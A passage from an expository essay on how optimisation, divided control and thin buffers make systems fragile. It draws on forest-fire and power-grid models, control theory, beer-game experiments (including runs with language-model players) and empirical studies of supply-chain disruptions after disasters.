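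Fragility therefore depends on what the designer optimises as well as how hard. The agency gap matters here too. If a forest's owner dreads a large fire but pays the manager according to average yield, the manager will choose the tuned design, because the pay doesn't reflect the owner's risk aversion.

Newman and colleagues warn that risk aversion could reduce performance more in other models. It also gives limited protection, because the designer still works from the same list of possible shocks. Smaller patches, for example, give little protection against a wind that carries fire over every firebreak.

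### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

Doyle had found an extreme version of this problem two decades earlier. A controller is a device that repeatedly measures a system and corrects it, as a thermostat does for a room. An engineer can choose a penalty, such as the squared error plus the squared effort of correcting it, and calculate the controller that minimises the average penalty. This is called an LQG controller when the system is linear and the disturbances and measurement errors follow bell-shaped distributions.

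A controller's *stability margin* is how far the real system can depart from the engineer's model before the corrections make errors grow instead of shrink. Control theorists had proved before 1978 that an optimal controller has a substantial margin if it can observe the system's whole state exactly. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there is no such guarantee when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

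The proof is a counterexample with only two state variables. Let *q* be the weight on errors relative to effort, and let σ be the strength of the disturbances. Define *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ). The system is unstable if it responds to corrections more strongly than the model predicts by a factor of more than

1 + 1/(*df*).

If *q* and σ are both 1, the controller fails when the real response is more than about 5.6% too strong. If both are a million, it fails when the response is more than about one part in a million too strong. The margin shrinks as the engineer puts more weight on accuracy, even though each controller is the best possible one for its stated objective.

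Here too, a single designer has an incomplete model of what can go wrong, since the objective assumes that the engineer knows exactly how the system responds. Doyle's result is a theorem, unlike the forest results. It shows that optimality doesn't guarantee robustness when measurements are noisy, but it doesn't show that most optimal controllers are fragile. Doyle concluded that engineers have to test the margins of each design. He also suggested designing the controller as if the system had additional noise, which gives up some performance under the original model in the hope of a wider margin.

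### The same forest with many owners

Large systems rarely have a single designer. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) divides the forest among separate owners. Each owner maximises the expected number of their own surviving trees, minus the cost of planting. Planting a tree may connect two clusters and expose many other people's trees to fire, but those trees don't count towards the owner's score.

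Vorobeychik and colleagues first analyse a forest in a single row of 10,000 sites. Lightning is equally likely to strike any site, and planting a tree costs half as much as a surviving tree is worth. A single owner does best by leaving a gap after about every 70 trees, so that a strike burns at most 0.7% of the row. If each site has a different owner, each plants as long as their own tree has at least a 50% chance of surviving. Runs of up to 5,000 trees can then form, and one strike could burn half the row. After planting costs, the forest is worth as much as about 4,860 surviving trees under a single owner. Under separate owners, it is worth about 2,500 in the best equilibrium and nothing in the worst.

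The simulation uses a grid of 128 by 128 sites with between 1 and 16,384 owners, who repeatedly adjust their planting in response to what the others have done. As the number of owners rises, the largest fires get larger. When every site has its own owner and planting costs nothing, everyone plants and a single lightning strike burns the whole forest.

More surprisingly, with intermediate numbers of owners, below 256, the forest's total value stays fairly close to the best possible in many of the simulations. Owners with reasonably large plots build firebreaks to protect them from careless neighbours, and some neighbours build firebreaks that benefit them both. These firebreaks are spread fairly evenly over the forest, whereas the single designer concentrates them where lightning is likely. When Vorobeychik and colleagues move the centre of the lightning to a random place, forests with 16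 to 1,024 owners lose much less of their value than the forest with a single designer.

Dividing control thus increases fragility by weakening protection that benefits others, but it can also reduce fragility by producing many separate defences that don't all depend on the same forecast. A hospital's own reserve of fluid is similar to an owner's firebreak, because it works whatever caused the shortage. The benefit of separate defences depends on plots being large enough for owners to find their own protection worthwhile. The results also rely on approximate equilibria, since finding exact ones on a grid this size would take far too much computation.

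### Schedules with too little slack

Delays spread between tasks that wait for one another, much as fire spreads between connected trees. For instance, a train may be unable to leave because its crew is still on another train. Transport planners deal with this by adding buffers to the timetable, such as a few extra minutes at each station.

Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*, study how large the buffer has to be. In their model, every task waits for *K* others from the previous step, and all tasks have the same buffer *B*. The delay of task *i* at step *t* is

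τᵢ(*t*) = max(0, largest delay among the *K* earlier tasks − *B*) + εᵢ(*t*).

The last term is a new random delay, independent of all the others. It follows an exponential distribution, so short delays are more common than long ones, and its average is the unit of time.

Suppose new delays average one minute and the buffer is five minutes. If the latest of the earlier tasks is seven minutes late, the next task is two minutes late plus its own new delay. If the latest is three minutes late, the buffer absorbs the whole delay, but the two unused minutes don't carry over to the next step.

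In a very large system where the *K* earlier tasks are chosen at random at each step, there is a critical buffer size *B*_c, which satisfies

*B*_c · exp(1 − *B*_c) = 1/*K*.

The buffer needed is 1 minute when each task waits for one other, about 2.7 minutes for two, 4.0 for five and 4.9 for ten. With five, the longest of the five new delays averages 2.3 minutes, but a buffer of that size is too small because delays left over from earlier steps increase the differences between tasks.

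Delays stay bounded if the buffer *B* is larger than the critical size *B*_c. If it is smaller, the average delay grows without limit, by *B*_c − *B* at each step. For example, with *K* at five and a buffer of 3.5 minutes, the average delay grows by about 49 minutes over a hundred steps. A buffer of 3.9 minutes is also too small, but the delay grows by only about nine minutes in that time. The change is therefore more gradual than in the supply-network precipice, where production drops at once.

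A buffer just above the critical size can still allow very long disruptions, which Moran and colleagues call avalanches. In one simulation with 10,000 tasks per step, the buffer was less than 0.2% above the critical value for a system of that size, and an avalanche lasted more than 24,000 steps. Ordinary random delays started it, without any outside shock.

The model derives the critical buffer from fixed rules but takes the actual buffer as given. *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems* (Moran, Pijpers and colleagues, 2023) also considers how operators choose that buffer. Buffers cost money, and competition pushes firms to cut them, especially after a long calm has made them look unnecessary. The article argues that if nearly all firms do this, the whole system should end up near the critical point. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) more cautiously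 says that short-sighted local savings may push a system there.

Fragility would then come from many private decisions, but neither work derives the buffers that operators would choose. An externality is plausible, because an operator who cuts a minute from the buffer keeps the saving and can pass up to a minute of extra delay on to everyone who waits. That is a reason to expect buffers that are too small, but not buffers close to the critical size. Operators may keep a comfortable margin if their own delays cost them enough in refunds and lost passengers. Elliott and colleagues, by contrast, derive the precipice from the choices of profit-seeking firms.

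Some of the model's other assumptions also matter, because real buffers vary from place to place, stocks can run out after several delays in a row, and a dispatcher can send a replacement crew. Moran and colleagues also run the model on real networks, using records of contacts between pupils at a high school and between workers in an office because detailed data on firms' deliveries and stocks are hard to obtain. The transition still appears, but it is smoother and comes at a smaller buffer. This supports the claim that the transition doesn't depend on a perfectly regular network, but it doesn't show that production networks are near the transition.

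Railways provide some more direct evidence that delays can spread this way. On 3 February 2012, winter weather caused scattered delays on the Dutch railways in the early morning. The delays worsened during the day until the operators lost track of the situation and a large part of the network shut down. But a single day can't show how close the timetable was to a critical point beforehand. Moran and colleagues call for empirical work on this question.

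### A power grid that returns to its limit

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues developed OPA, a model in which a power grid can stay near its limit even though nobody cuts a buffer to save money. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (2020) describes the model, which combines a process that plays out within a day with one that takes years.

Each simulated day works as follows:

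1. Demand varies at random, and each transmission line has a small chance of failing.
2. The operator distributes power to meet demand within the limits of the remaining lines and generators.
3. Overloaded lines may fail, which shifts power onto other lines. The operator then redistributes power, and this repeats until no more lines fail.
4. If the operator has to cut off more than a tiny share of demand, the day is a blackout.

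In the model that *Resilience and performance of the power grid* (2020) applies to the Balearic Islands, demand grows by about 2% a year and generating capacity expands to keep up. Engineers also raise the limits of lines that overloaded or failed in a blackout.

These rules keep the grid close to its critical capacity. When the grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare, so engineers upgrade few lines and rising demand uses up the excess. Blackouts then become frequent, and engineers upgrade more lines. For example, if demand on one line grows by 2% a year and engineers raise its limit by 10% each time it overloads, the line overloads about every five years. Between overloads, it carries from 91% to 100% of its limit. The line's initial spare capacity makes no difference in the long run.

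Physicists call this *self-organised criticality*, because the system reaches a critical state without anyone steering it there. Fragility in this model comes from growing demand together with a repair rule that reacts to the last failure, not from a single designer who tunes the grid or from competing firms. How close the grid runs to its limit is a result of the model, but the repair rule is an assumption, and a different rule can give a different result. If the engineers in the example raised the limit by 50% each time, the line would overload only about every twenty years, and would carry 67% of its limit after each upgrade. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) uses a simpler model with the same kind of repair rule, and examines maintenance strategies that suppress large blackouts by moving the grid away from the critical state.

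It is uncertain whether real grids behave like this. *Improving power-grid systems via topological changes* (2023) cites work by Carreras and colleagues that reported evidence of self-organised criticality in a historical series of blackouts. But *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) concludes that there isn't enough statistical evidence that real networks organise themselves in this way. It also discusses another explanation for the power law in blackout sizes, that demand is very unevenly distributed. If a few places use far more power than the rest, a few blackouts will be far larger too, even without feedback from repairs. Carlson and Doyle suggest a further explanation, based on their view that the electricity network is a highly optimised system.

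All three explanations imply a few very large blackouts among many small ones, so the distribution of sizes can't easily distinguish them. A single event, such as the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal described below, can't distinguish them either. Records of when engineers upgraded each line, and how heavily it was loaded at the time, would be a better test. If the OPA model is right, upgrades should mostly follow failures, and loads should gradually rise back towards the limit between upgrades.

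## Experiments with people and AI agents

Participants in an experiment choose their own actions, whereas a programmer sets the behaviour of every forester, engineer or dispatcher in a simulation. The researcher controls what the participants know, what they earn and whom they depend on. The best-known experiment on supply chains is the beer game, a board game that MIT developed to teach management students about systems with delays. Its players share a single goal, so an incomplete objective can't explain the instability they produce.

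### One change in demand

Four players manage a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, a player receives goods from the supplier, ships what the customer has ordered and places a new order. Goods take at least four weeks to arrive after an order, or three at the factory. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. Players may not consult one another, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy. The players try to minimise their team's total costs, and the team with the lowest costs wins the money that all the teams have staked.

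Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied how teams in a supply-chain game respond to a single rise in consumer purchases, from four cases a week to eight in week five. In the eleven games he analysed in his 1987 working paper, orders varied more at each stage further from the consumer, a pattern that researchers call the *bullwhip effect*. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average, a rise of 28 after consumer purchases rose by only 4. Backlogs reached an average of 35 cases, and a few weeks later players had surpluses of about 40. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used no more information than the players had. Sterman tuned the rule by simulating this game many times, so the comparison somewhat overstates the rule's advantage.

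Sterman attributes the swings mainly to players forgetting what they have already ordered. Suppose a wholesaler wants 12 cases in stock and has only 4. One extra order of 8 would be enough. But goods take four weeks to arrive, and a wholesaler who looks only at the shelf will order 8 extra cases every week, or 32 in all, before the first arrive. The distributor sees a surge in orders and then almost none. He estimates that, on average, players took account of only about a third of the goods they had on order.

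Most players blamed outside events, although consumer demand hadn't changed since week five. People who believe their customers caused the trouble have little reason to change their own orders, so experience may not correct the mistake.

Sterman had records of about 48 games but discarded most of them because of bookkeeping errors. Confused teams were probably more likely to make such errors, so the games he kept may have been among the calmer ones.

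### Sensible orders that also swing

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, show that players who make no mistakes can produce the same pattern. They begin with a case in which it doesn't arise. Past sales tell a shop nothing new about future demand, the supplier can always deliver after a fixed delay, placing an order costs nothing extra, and the price never changes. The shop then does best to order exactly what it has just sold, so its orders vary no more than its sales. Relaxing any one of these conditions can make orders vary more:

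- **Forecasts.** A shop that sees sales jump may reasonably expect high demand to continue. It orders enough to replace what it sold, plus extra stock for the weeks ahead.
- **Rationing.** Suppose two shops each need 100 cases, but the supplier has only 100 and divides them in proportion to orders. If one shop orders 200 and the other 100, the first gets 67. If both order 200, each gets 50, as they would have with honest orders, and the supplier sees twice the true demand.
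- **Batches.** If each delivery carries a fixed charge, a shop that sells 10 cases a week may order 40 every four weeks.
- **Prices.** A temporary discount leads buyers to stock up, and they order little afterwards.

For forecasts, they calculate the size of the effect. Suppose demand in each period equals a constant, plus ρ times demand in the previous period, plus random noise, with ρ between 0 and 1. If goods take ν periods to arrive, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is

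1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(ν+1))(1 − ρ^(ν+2)) / (1 − ρ).

When ρ is 0.5, orders have 1.75 times the variance of sales if goods arrive immediately, and 2.8 times if delivery takes three periods. The proof assumes that shops can return unwanted stock at no cost, which Lee and colleagues admit is unusual.

These buyers keep their own costs down, but the supplier pays for overtime, idle capacity and extra storage. The swings are therefore partly an externality, and better judgement by each buyer would not remove that part. Lee and colleagues recommend changing the arrangements between firms, for instance by letting suppliers see actual sales as well as orders. Sterman's explanation suggests that training the people who place the orders would help.

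Both explanations fit the original beer game, because the players didn't know how demand would develop. They could reasonably read a jump from four cases to eight as a sign of further growth. Lee and colleagues, who had run the game themselves, agree that players also forget what they have ordered.

### Removing the rational causes

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, separated the two explanations. They told players that consumers would buy between 0 and 8 cases a week, with every number equally likely, and left this written on a board throughout the game. Prices were constant, the factory had unlimited capacity and there was no fixed charge for placing an order. None of the four rational causes applied, so in theory each player should have passed on the orders they received.

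Eleven teams of students played for 48 weeks. The variance of orders increased at 27 of the 33 links between players. Factory orders had about 5.4 times the variance of retail orders, close to the 5.5 in Sterman's games. All 44 players gave less weight to goods on order than to goods in stock. Five teams of logistics professionals, many of whom already knew the game, also increased the variance at 75% of links, so the result doesn't depend on students' inexperience alone. However, the professionals were unpaid volunteers and the sample was small.

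Misjudgement alone can therefore produce the bullwhip effect, but the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from misjudgement in real supply chains. Real buyers also face discounts, delivery charges and rationing, which Croson and Donohue deliberately excluded.

In a second study, everyone on the team saw a chart of all four stock levels. This made orders less variable, mainly at the distributor and factory, but variance still increased at 23 of 33 links. Of the 44 players, 42 still gave too little weight to goods on order, the mistake behind the swings.

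### Distrust and spare stock

*Order Stability in Supply Chains*, by Croson, Donohue and colleagues, reports a baseline experiment with a simpler version of the game, in which consumers bought exactly four cases every week and everybody knew it. Each player started with no stock, no backlog and four cases due to arrive each week. A team would have had zero costs if all four players had ordered four cases every week, but the median team's costs were $9,151.

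The swings began without an outside shock, when 72% of players ordered an amount other than four, usually a larger one. Some explained afterwards that they knew four was the best order but wanted a reserve because they didn't trust their teammates to order four. Their suppliers had no stock either, so an order for extra cases immediately created a backlog. A precaution that made sense for one player therefore disrupted the rest of the chain. Firms that have all cut their buffers may face the same difficulty if they try to rebuild them at the same time.

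Croson and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. In one version they announced the best ordering rule to everyone. In another, each person played with three automated partners that followed the rule. In the last, they didn't announce the rule, but every player started with 12 cases in stock.

| Version | Median standard deviation of orders | Median share of goods on order that players considered |
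|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.7 | 8% |
| Best rule announced | 5.4 | 10% |
| Three automated partners | 1.7 (baseline retailers: 3.9) | 14% |
| Twelve cases in stock | 3.8 | 24% |

The table compares players who had automated partners with retailers because both groups faced perfectly steady orders. Swings shrank in every version, but players still failed to account for most of what they had already ordered. The differences in the last column may be due to chance.

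Distrust seems to be only part of the explanation, since about 70% of people still departed from ordering four cases without provocation when they knew that their partners were automated and would follow the rule. Players in the calmer versions also seemed to react less strongly to shortages, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. In a simulation with typical baseline habits, each player orders 47% of any shortfall every week, factory orders first peak at 16 cases, and the team's costs are $1,650. Cutting the 47% to 28% lowers the peak to 10 cases and the costs to $1,332. When players forget the orders already on their way, working harder to reach their own stock targets makes the whole chain less stable.

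The version with spare stock is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a buffer helps a whole system. Under perfect play, with every player ordering four cases a week, the twelve extra cases at each stage would have gone unused and cost the team $1,152 over the game, compared with nothing in the baseline. With real players, they reduced median costs from $9,151 to $1,890, so the more robust chain was also much cheaper. The size of this saving depends on a backlog costing twice as much as stock, and Croson and colleagues note that reserves may not be worthwhile for perishable or custom-made goods.

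Beer-game teams have the right objective and still perform badly, so large swings in a real supply chain are not, on their own, evidence that its managers had incomplete objectives. The game also can't show the kind of collapse the precipice model predicts, because customers wait for late goods instead of going elsewhere, no firm goes bankrupt, and the factory can always make more.

### A bonus for quantity

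In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested whether an incomplete objective changes behaviour by changing what workers in Chinese factories were rewarded for. Managers there counted each worker's output but couldn't tell who had made a faulty unit. The researchers' 2015 draft describes nine sessions at five firms, with 126 workers who did jobs such as packing clocks and assembling parts. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment, and inspectors secretly checked every unit they made.

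After a few hours of normal work, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, which was about 24% above average output. The others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next round, the two groups swapped. In one session, the average bonus was 25 yuan on top of ordinary daily pay of 60 to 65 yuan.

The bonus raised output by 16% compared with the encouraging letter, and raised the defect rate by 72%. This is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when a principal rewards only one of two tasks that compete for effort. However, the effect depended strongly on how the factory normally paid its workers:

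| Usual pay | Change in output | Change in defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hourly wage | +29% | +97% |
| Payment per unit | +4% | No significant change |

Hong and colleagues suggest that workers on piece rates were already producing close to their limit, so the bonus could change little. The factories, not the researchers, chose the usual form of pay, and different factories did different work. The comparison between forms of pay is therefore weaker evidence than the effect of the bonus itself.

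Defects were rare. With the encouraging letter, workers made about 1.2% of the mistakes they could have made, and with the bonus they made 1.6%. A group that made 1,000 units with the letter would make about 1,160 with the bonus. If each unit could have only one defect, that would mean about 153 more sound units and 7 more faulty ones. Hong and colleagues confirm that output rose even after they subtracted defects. Whether the employer gained depends on how much each defect matters. In a session on alarm devices, a badly folded instruction sheet and a badly fitted circuit each counted as one defect.

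The omitted attribute fell but stayed well above its minimum, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem it falls all the way. Workers may care about quality for its own sake, or fear that somebody will notice very poor work. Visibility does seem to matter, since an earlier study in one of the same factories found no such trade-off in jobs where managers *could* observe quality. A hospital can count the stock on its shelves but can't easily observe how reliable a supplier is, so a bonus for low prices may harm supplier reliability more than stock.

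The results, which cover individual delegates over about three days, support the first two steps of the argument. They don't bear on the later steps, because each worker did a separate task and one person's defects didn't affect anyone else's output.

### AI agents in the same games

Even simple automated players can do better than people in the beer game. Sterman replaced each player with a rule fitted to that player's decisions. Costs fell by about 5% because the rule was more consistent from week to week. With the best settings, the rule cut costs by about 90%. Automating the players therefore saves little if the rules reproduce their habits.

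A language model playing the role of a manager might apply the standard ordering rule from a textbook, or it might make the mistakes that people usually make. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats Croson and Donohue's two treatments, with and without shared stock information, with language models as the players. Each treatment has 11 groups that play for 48 weeks, or 88 simulated managers in all. The aim is to test whether models can stand in for people in research on operations. A model does this well if it neglects goods on order about as much as people do, but a firm that delegates its ordering to an AI agent wants one that takes those goods into account.

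Language models also let researchers control how players think, which they can't reliably set or measure in people. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) uses them for this reason, and attributes the bullwhip effect to players who reason to different depths about one another. This approach might help settle what Croson and colleagues left open. If an agent that plans well still orders too much when its partners plan badly, but not when they plan well, distrust is a likely cause.

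Eleven human teams contain 44 people with different habits, but eleven teams of agents that all run on one model may share the same blind spot, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. In actual use, a shared blind spot could make every stage of a chain overreact at once. But copies of one model might also predict one another more easily, which would reduce the uncertainty that led human players to build reserves.

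Two descriptions of the beer game for AI agents also give the players different objectives. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), all the players try to meet demand at the lowest total cost for the chain. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025), each stage tries to meet its customer's orders at the lowest cost of stock and shortages. If each stage counts only its own costs, its objective leaves out the backlogs and surpluses that its orders cause elsewhere.

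*LLMs for Supply Chain Management* also has agents compete on price. In one opening round, an agent charged 40 and sold 60 units for a profit of 1,200, while its rival charged 70 to test demand and sold nothing. One round between two firms provides little evidence about fragility, but the set-up is more like a market than the beer game is, because buyers can choose between suppliers.

### Varying the objective and the number of delegates together

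If the full argument is right, an incomplete objective does more harm when many connected delegates share it. Testing this requires varying both the completeness of the objective and the number of delegates, which none of the studies with human participants does. The beer-game experiments change what players know, who their partners are and how much stock they have, but always use four positions and a shared goal. The factory experiment changes the reward but not how workers depend on one another. The rerun with language models keeps Croson and Donohue's design, so it varies only information.

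An experiment could run the beer game in chains of two, four and eight stages, with agents minimising the whole chain's costs in one version and only their own in the other. If incomplete objectives reinforce one another, the gap in cost per stage between the two versions should widen as the chain gets longer. If the gap stays the same, the losses merely add up. Running each version with the same model for every agent, and then with different models, would help separate the effect of the objective from that of a shared blind spot.

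The experiment would need a supply failure too. In Croson and colleagues' game, spare stock protected players only against one another's orders, so the result can't show how much it would help if a factory stopped. Rare failures are hard to study with people. If a factory had a 1 in 500 chance of stopping in any week, only about 9% of 48-week games would include a stoppage. Researchers could trigger a failure in every game, but players who expected this would prepare for it. AI agents can play for thousands of simulated weeks, so they could meet failures at a realistic rate. An agent scored on cost could also go long enough without a failure to decide that its spare stock was unnecessary.

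## Statistics on firms and supply disruptions

Economists have records of how hundreds of thousands of firms fared after storms, earthquakes and the pandemic. There is direct evidence that damage at one firm spreads to others, and weaker evidence that firms with small buffers lose more. The claim that firms hold smaller buffers than would be best for society still rests mostly on models. People who cite these records often fail to distinguish the three claims.

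### From suppliers to their customers

If a supplier and its customer both lose sales in the same quarter, the supplier may have failed to deliver, or demand may have fallen for both. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, separate these explanations by studying major natural disasters in the United States. Listed American firms must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, which partly shows who supplies whom. The sample includes 2,051 customer firms between 1978 and 2013.

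The difference-in-differences method takes the change in a firm's sales growth after a disaster strikes one of its suppliers and subtracts the change over the same period at firms whose suppliers were not hit. By this measure, sales growth fell by about 3 percentage points, or by 1.9 after adjusting for trends in the firm's state and industry. Average sales growth in the sample was about 10%.

This effect is surprisingly large because these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of a customer's costs. A disaster lowered a supplier's own sales growth by roughly 3 to 5 points. If such a supplier delivers 5% less, the missing goods are worth about 0.13% of the customer's costs, but the customer's sales growth falls by roughly twenty times as much. Barrot and Sauvagnat think the 2.5% is probably an underestimate, but even so, most of the gap between the missing goods and the lost sales growth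 remains.

The likely reason is that one missing part can hold up a whole product. Customers lost significant sales only when the supplier hit by a disaster made something hard to replace, judged by its research spending, its patents or the type of goods it sold. This fits the precipice model's assumption of tailored inputs. The customers' other suppliers also lost sales, even though no disaster had hit them.

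Two checks support this reading. Disasters that hit a supplier had no effect on its customers at times when the two firms weren't trading, so a fall in demand around the disaster is an unlikely explanation. Customers' sales also didn't rise above normal afterwards, which suggests that they never recovered the lost sales.

Customers lost $2.40 in sales for each dollar of sales that their affected suppliers lost. But a customer's sales include the value of the parts it buys, so adding up sales counts some goods twice. The ratio for lost output would be smaller.

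### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

American disclosure rules reveal only the largest trading links. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) uses much fuller data from a Japanese credit agency, which asks firms to list their suppliers and customers. The data cover about half of all Japanese firms. In March 2011 an earthquake, a tsunami and a nuclear accident struck four prefectures that produced only 4.6% of the country's output.

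Carvalho and colleagues sort firms by how many trading links separate them from the disaster area. They leave out all firms headquartered in the four prefectures, and compare the others with firms in the same prefecture and industry that are at least five links away.

| Position relative to firms in the disaster area | Change in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Direct customers | −3.8 |
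| Customers' customers | −2.8 |
| Four links down the chain | −2.1 |
| Direct suppliers | −3.1 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | −2.1 |
| Four links up the chain | −1.0 |

In the year before the earthquake, these groups had grown at about the same rate as the comparison firms. The pattern also holds in western Japan, where the electricity grid runs at a different frequency and the 2011 power shortages had little effect. When Carvalho and colleagues replaced the real trading links with random ones, the pattern almost disappeared.

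The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. Among firms with a single plant, which can't have had a damaged factory elsewhere, direct customers and suppliers lost 2.3 points. The comparison group, firms five links away, is also unusual because few Japanese firms are that far from any others. An earlier version of the study, a discussion paper by Carvalho, Nirei and Saito, found a negative but statistically insignificant effect on firms with suppliers in the affected areas. The later version uses a different design and its checks are persuasive, but estimates that change this much between versions deserve some caution.

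Carvalho and colleagues fit a model to the same data and estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. In a version of the model with no trade between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the loss is 0.21 points, so trading links more than doubled the loss.

Japan's economy did not come close to collapse. Its industrial output fell by 13.4% in April 2011, but a year after the earthquake it was growing at its earlier rate again. This doesn't refute the precipice model, because that model describes what happens when every link weakens slightly. But the estimates imply that firms can partly replace one input with another over a year, which challenges one of the model's assumptions. Barrot and Sauvagnat's quarterly results fit a model in which replacement is much harder. Both results could be right if firms need several months to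 find a substitute.

A disaster's location can matter more than its size. The model gives a better than even chance over thirty years that the expected earthquake in Tokai, a centre of Japanese manufacturing, will reduce growth by about half a percentage point, and a chance of more than 10% that the loss will reach about 2.2 points.

### Suppliers that firms share without knowing it

The 2011 disaster also stopped the German company Merck's plant at Onahama, in Fukushima prefecture. It was then the world's only source of Xirallic, a pigment that gives car paint a glittering finish. Several carmakers, including Ford, Chrysler and Toyota, ran short of certain colours at the same time. They were competitors and bought their paint through separate channels, so they would not have found the common dependence by checking their lists of direct suppliers.

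Some overlap between firms' suppliers is visible. Barrot and Sauvagnat quote Ford's chief executive, who told the US Senate in 2008 that Ford and its domestic competitors had "80 percent overlap in supplier networks". He was explaining why a rival's collapse would threaten Ford. The collapse could ruin shared suppliers, so in this case competitors had a reason to want one another to survive.

A second supplier can lose much of its benefit if both suppliers depend on the same source. Suppose a firm has two suppliers for a part, and each fails in 5% of years. If the failures are independent, the firm loses both in 0.25% of years. But if both suppliers buy from a plant that stops in 2% of years, and these stoppages are part of each supplier's 5%, the firm loses both in about 2.1% of years. That is more than eight times as often, although the firm's purchasing records look the same in both cases.

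### The firms whose failure would reach furthest

*Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) uses value added tax records to reconstruct the trading links between 91,595 Hungarian firms. For each firm, it calculates an economic systemic risk index, the share of the network's output that would be affected if the firm failed and no other firm replaced its output or its demand.

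The calculation removes one firm and traces the effects on its suppliers, which lose a customer, and on its customers, which lose an input. How much a customer's output falls depends on whether the input is essential. A tyre maker that loses half its rubber makes half as many tyres, but one that loses its consultants makes almost as many as before. The main version treats all physical inputs as essential for manufacturers and other physical producers, and none as essential for service firms. Firms with a small share of their market are easier to replace.

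Thirty-two firms, or 0.035% of the total, have an index of about 23%. Only 165 firms are above 1%. Among ordinary firms the index tends to rise with size, but the top 32 include both large firms and firms thousands of times smaller. About two thirds of the 32 depend on one another so closely that if one fails, they all do. The rest supply this core, directly or indirectly, so the failure of even a small one can stop it.

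The 32 risks therefore overlap heavily, because most of the output lost is the same in each case. The results also depend on which inputs are assumed to be essential. If every input is essential, 66 firms have an index of about 42%, but no such group exists if none is.

No real failure has tested these figures, and they are probably too high for most disruptions. If each of the 32 firms had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, Hungary would have about a 28% chance every year of a disruption that affected almost a quarter of its output, but it doesn't suffer such disruptions every few years. Either these firms fail much more rarely, or stocks, repairs and substitutes usually contain the damage. The ranking of firms may still be useful to a government that can protect only a few of them. Diem and colleagues suggest that back-up suppliers could reduce the risk from some of the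 most dangerous firms.

*Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) looks for a remedy by changing who trades with whom in data on firms in Hungary and Ecuador, with the aim of lowering the average index. The national networks are too large to recalculate after every change, so the paper uses parts of them, such as manufacturing in Hungary. The Hungarian data show which firms trade but not how much, so it is harder to tell whether a new supplier could handle the orders. Firms would also have little reason to make such changes on their own, since most of the losses counted in the index fall on others.

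### Lean firms in good years and bad

None of this shows that thin buffers make the damage worse. To test that, researchers need to know which firms keep little stock. Ortiz (2022), in *Spread Too Thin*, searched news reports and company filings to find the year in which each of about 200 listed American manufacturers adopted just-in-time production, which means ordering materials often and in small amounts instead of storing them.

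After adoption, a firm's inventory fell by 13% relative to its sales, and its sales rose by 9%. Adopters' sales growth was also about 7% less volatile than other firms'. On these figures, lean firms are more efficient and steadier in ordinary times.

But adopters' sales follow the wider economy more closely than other manufacturers' do. When GDP growth is one percentage point higher, sales growth is about 1.6 points higher at other manufacturers and 2.1 points higher at adopters. Each adopter is therefore steadier than other firms but more likely to have a bad year when everyone else does, much like Wagner's diversified banks.

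To see why this matters, suppose the standard deviation of sales growth is 20 points at an ordinary firm and 18.6 at a lean one, and that GDP growth has a standard deviation of 2 points. In a group of a thousand firms, most of the individual swings cancel out, and what remains comes mainly from GDP. The standard deviation of the group's average growth is about 3.3 points for ordinary firms and 4.2 for lean ones. The lean group is less stable, although every firm in it is more stable. (This treats the swings in GDP as given, whereas in a real economy the firms' own sales are part of GDP.)

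The evidence from disasters is thinner. In the 2022 version, a weather disaster near a firm's headquarters lowers sales by about 1% at non-adopters and by a further 3% at adopters. The extra loss is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to slightly below zero. Ortiz (2023), a revision of the same paper, looks at weather that strikes a firm's supplier, which is closer to the question. In its preferred estimates, adopters' sales fall by 8.6% more than non-adopters', and their employment by 6.6% more. But these estimates come from only 172 firms, and with looser controls the extra losses are 2.5% and 1.4%, neither significant. The revision also finds that adopters' sales are 30 to 50% more sensitive to a rise in unfilled orders across the economy.

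Ortiz states that the results from company data are not causal. More productive firms may be more likely to adopt just-in-time production, which would explain part of the rise in sales. Adopters might also buy more specialised parts than other firms, in which case they would lose more when a supplier failed, however much stock they held. Comparing the same firm's losses in similar disasters before and after adoption would be more convincing, but few firms have had such disasters both before and after.

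Even if the estimates are causal, they don't show that managers cut stock too far. In Barrot and Sauvagnat's sample, a disaster struck at least one of a firm's suppliers in 1.4% of quarters, or about 5.5% of years. An extra loss of 8.6% in those years averages roughly 0.5% of sales a year, against a gain of 9%. Sales aren't profits, and both figures are rough, but a perfectly faithful manager could reasonably accept this trade-off. The data also don't include how firms scored their managers, so they can't show whether an agency gap played any part.

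### What lean production does to a whole economy

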